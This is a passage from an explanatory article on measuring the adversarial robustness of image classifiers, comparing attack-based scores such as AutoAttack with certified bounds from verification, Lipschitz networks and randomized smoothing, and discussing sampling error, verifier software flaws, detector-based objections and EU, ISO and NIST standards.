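| 5 | −3.0 | 0.0 | Not robust |
| 8 | −10.2 | −5.4 | Not robust |

At a budget of 4, the bound is too pessimistic because it combines the worst values of all three terms, which can't occur together in a single picture. If the verifier splits the problem into four cases by the signs of u and v, the lower bounds are 0.2, 0.6, 2.2 and 5.0, all positive, so the picture is robust. Verifiers for real networks usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off.

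Developers can make the proof easier by training the network for it. Surprisingly, interval bounds, which are the loosest, work better for training than tighter ones. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness of interval bounds. The best recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training.

Another approach limits how sensitive the network can be. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, explain that a network has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never change by more than L times the change in the input. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin M, then under the ℓ2 norm the prediction can't change within a distance of

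$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

A single pass through the network gives the margin M, so computing the certificate takes very little computation once L is known. A large margin alone does not establish robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. On the same image, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

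Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it uses only the answers. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies them all and returns the most common class. If the top class has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up p_B, the answer stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

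where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one, and it holds only with a chosen level of confidence because the probabilities are estimates. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 99.3%, which limits R to about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies the limit is about 3.8σ.

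Smoothing suits some norms much better than others. To cover the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate has to reach a distance of 1.74. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to label more than 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 75.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, enough to move three color values from one extreme to the other.

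*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports a certified accuracy of 41.78% on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 54.75% clean accuracy. The method adds millions of generated images to the training data of SortNet, a network with a limited Lipschitz constant. The 41.78% is still higher than the best result, 40.39%, in the comparison of methods in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

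Altstidl and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 69.05% under an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that budget allows a change of only 0.65/255 per value, compared with 8/255 under the ℓ∞ budget. More recent ℓ2 work has improved on earlier results. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 points over earlier networks of this type.

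### Where both bounds exist

For the most robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, the proven minimum accuracy under attack was 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%. Of the 10,000 digits, 9,332 are therefore proven robust, 604 are known not to be, and 64 are undecided. The network's developers had reported 96.38% under their own attack. AutoAttack lowered that by 2.42 points, and if the proof is correct, no future attack can lower it by more than another 0.64 points.

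Melis and colleagues report both figures for newer networks. They first trained a teacher network with ordinary adversarial training, then trained a student network of the same design to imitate it while keeping the student's own interval bounds tight.

| Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
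| MNIST, 0.3 | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the bounds are less than a point apart for the student and 42 points apart for its teacher, although the two networks have the same architecture. The width of the gap therefore depends mainly on whether the network was trained to be provable, not on the data set. On CIFAR-10 this training also lowers clean accuracy, which at 8/255 is almost 20 points lower for the student than for its teacher.

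The zeros for the teachers are based on only ten images, because Melis and colleagues stopped after the verifier had failed on the first ten, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. A verifier that could certify a tenth of all the images would still be fairly likely to fail on all ten. The zeros also don't suggest that the teachers are weak, because the verifier ran out of time without finding adversarial examples. The teachers' true robust accuracy may well be close to the AutoAttack figure.

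Nearly all the leading models on RobustBench lack a useful proven lower bound on their accuracy under attack. The top CIFAR-10 network keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, 32 points above the best certified result, but this is an estimate that a better attack could reduce. Someone who chooses the certified network instead gets a proof, but only for about four images in ten.

### Other changes and other images

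A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one color value by 127 steps out of 255, about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so a model with a perfect ℓ∞ score could still fail against such an attack. Talluri ran ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on ten models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard and reports that testing several norms exposed failures that don't show up in the usual score. Rotations, stickers and changes of color fall outside all three norms. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and write that a good result on their benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy.

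Attacks and proofs also concern particular images. A certified accuracy of 93.32% covers 10,000 digits and proves nothing about any other digit. Carlini and colleagues consider this a key limitation and contrast such results with the proofs that cryptographers have for their algorithms.

Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing can certify a model's prediction for any new image as it arrives, but as Brau and colleagues point out, the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. Certifying that it is correct would require already having the correct label. If the model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every image within the certified distance.

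Experiments are needed to show how far a score carries over to images from other sources. Croce and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models on several variants of the data set, including newly collected images, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the original tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants too. The ranking of models thus seems to carry over better than their scores.

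Robust accuracy also varies between classes, which the average doesn't show. For ℓ∞ changes, it is much lower for deer than for most other classes, so an attacker who can choose which images to alter would start with images of deer.

### Sampling error

Even for new images from the same source, a score is an estimate. With n test images and a measured accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is about

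$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is 0.9 points with 10,000 images and 2.8 points with 1,000. Croce and Hein used all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 for ImageNet, so the 27.6% they measured for an adversarially trained ImageNet network could be off by almost 3 points in either direction.

For the MNIST network with both bounds, sampling error now adds more uncertainty than the choice of attack. The network's robust accuracy on the test set lies in a range 0.64 points wide. For new digits of the same kind, the range is about 92.8% to 94.4%, more than twice as wide.

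Comparing two models is easier because evaluators test both on the same images, and only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. Suppose two CIFAR-10 models differ in this way on 1,000 of the 10,000 images. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.3 percentage points, so a lead of 0.7 points is probably real, while a lead of 0.2 points may be luck.

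Testing on more images reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for a weak attack. Sampling error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, while a weak attack can only raise it. The score for adversarial interpolation training fell 32 points under AutoAttack, far more than a sampling margin of ±0.9 would have covered.

### Tuning to the standard attack

Developers can optimize a defense against a public standard attack. Someone who tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score is selecting for robustness, but also for weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. They can do this without intending to cheat, as when PGD scores favored the TRADES networks with masked gradients.

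Adversarial training makes the problem more direct because the network trains on the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack is the strongest one known, since the network may have learned to defeat only that attack. Most adversarially trained networks are trained with PGD, and half of AutoAttack is based on PGD. The other half, FAB and Square Attack, reduces this risk, as do the outside results on RobustBench.

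An AutoAttack score is therefore stronger evidence for a network whose developers ran AutoAttack once, at the end, than for one they adjusted until the score stopped rising. Developers seldom report how many versions they tried. The older models on RobustBench can't have been adjusted this way, because their developers finished them before AutoAttack existed.

### Errors in the proof software

A proof about a network assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A rounding error in a verifier can therefore lead it to certify an image that has an adversarial example.

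Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues checked the software behind GloRo, a well-known type of certified network, by writing a certifier and formally proving it correct. They found flaws in the original software that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the original software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for too many images for that figure to be correct.

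One flaw in many certifiers is that they estimate the Lipschitz constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the true constant is 2 and the program stops at 1.6, dividing by the smaller number gives a false radius of 0.625 instead of the correct 0.5. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this, because stopping early then makes the radius too small instead of too large. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the rounding problem, using the same image classifiers as Tobler and colleagues.

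Low-precision arithmetic can introduce further errors. LipNeXt trains in low precision to save computation, and Brau and colleagues note that its guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the entire process, not just the final certification step.

Certificates are still useful despite these errors, since developers can fix the software and check it formally. But the errors are a good reason to attack certified models as well. If an attack succeeds on even one certified image, either the proof or the software is wrong. Melis and colleagues report AutoAttack results next to their certificates, and the certified figure is lower in every case, as expected if the certificates are valid.

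### Whether 8/255 is a realistic budget

Another objection is that the usual test measures the wrong thing, even if its score is accurate. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically large because even a simple detector can detect them.

Their detector computes the spatial frequencies in an image, or in the network's internal signals, and passes them to a standard classifier trained to recognize altered images. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training, and counted an attack as successful only if it both fooled the network and escaped the detector. The table gives the results for the version that uses a random forest as the classifier.

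| Attack | Fools the network | Also escapes the detector (image only) | Also escapes the detector (internal signals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

AutoAttack also became easier to detect as resolution rose. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 11% of its examples escaped the image-only detector, compared with 4.33% at 64 by 64 pixels. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to practical uses, and that such a harsh benchmark could discourage useful defenses.

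AutoAttack is probably easier to detect than DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack because it makes larger changes to the input. The other two search for the smallest change that works, which is tiny on an undefended network. AutoAttack's main components use as much of the perturbation budget as helps raise the loss, because a smaller change has no advantage in a robustness test. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack easier to detect, but none of its components was designed to evade detection.

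A real attacker would try to evade the detector. Because a detector is part of the defense, the 2019 guide requires testing it against an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors this way in 2017. The detector of Lorenz and colleagues did poorly even against older attacks that weren't designed to evade it. It missed about half of the DeepFool examples, roughly as many as guessing would. It would also inconvenience ordinary users, since its published scores imply that the image-only version rejected about 8% of unaltered images, assuming the test set had equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. These results don't establish that a classifier with this detector would be safe at 8/255.

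The objection is partly right. Most attackers outside a laboratory have no reason to stay within 8/255, and some have good reason to use much less. It would therefore be more useful to know a model's accuracy at a range of budgets than at one, and high-resolution images deserve more attention than they get. The 8/255 budget is best understood as a fixed setting for comparing models, like the speed in a crash test, rather than as a prediction of what attackers will do.

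### What past failures say about the next defense

Researchers have broken ten of ten detectors (2017), most of nine conference defenses (2018), all thirteen defenses in a later group (2020) and most of twelve language-model defenses (2025). These defenses weren't a random sample, so we can't conclude from this record that the next defense to pass its inventors' tests will almost certainly fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, people who attack defenses have good reason to pick ones that look weak, and researchers rarely publish failed attacks.

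The 2018 study is the best basis for estimating how often defenses rely on masked gradients, because it included every defense that met a fixed rule. Seven of its nine defenses relied on them, and the other two were forms of adversarial training. With only nine cases, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 40% to 97%.

In Croce and Hein's larger sample, 27% of the deterministic models lost more than 10 points, and including the models they couldn't obtain might well have raised this rate.

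Both studies re-tested defenses that had passed only their inventors' own tests. RobustBench is a better guide to models already tested with AutoAttack. Later results lowered only four of its 98 CIFAR-10 scores by more than 2 points, all for models with unconventional designs. The general failure rate is probably higher than this 4%, because many of the other models may have faced no outside attack and the leaderboard excludes the kinds of defense that are hardest to test.

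A passed test is therefore stronger evidence for some kinds of defense than for others. Suppose that 70% of defenses with an unfamiliar mechanism are weak, that 5% of conventional adversarially trained networks are weak, and that a test wrongly passes 30% of weak defenses but never fails a strong one. These figures are invented, but not implausible. After passing, the unfamiliar defense still has a 41% chance of being weak, compared with under 2% for the conventional one. The same score can be enough to justify confidence in the conventional defense while leaving good reason to test the unfamiliar one with a tailored attack.

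The risk today may also be lower than the older failures suggest, because people who propose defenses now test them more carefully than they did in 2018. But the results for language models are a reason for caution, because researchers in that new area repeated many of the old mistakes.

### What official standards ask for

None of the main official documents treats passing an attack test as proof of robustness. NIST's report AI 100-2 is a guide to terminology and known attacks, and sets no test or minimum score. It presents adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defenses against adversarial examples, and discusses their limitations.

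The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing it. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which can yield proofs of the kind described above. These methods check a stated property, and the people applying them have to decide which property and what range of changes matter for their system.

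Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must address inputs designed to make the model err, and the article names adversarial examples. It specifies no perturbation norm or budget and no minimum robust accuracy, but it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

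Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that conforms to an officially recognized European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A new attack could still break a system that is legally presumed to comply. Article 15 also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so a good result from before a system went on sale may not be enough.
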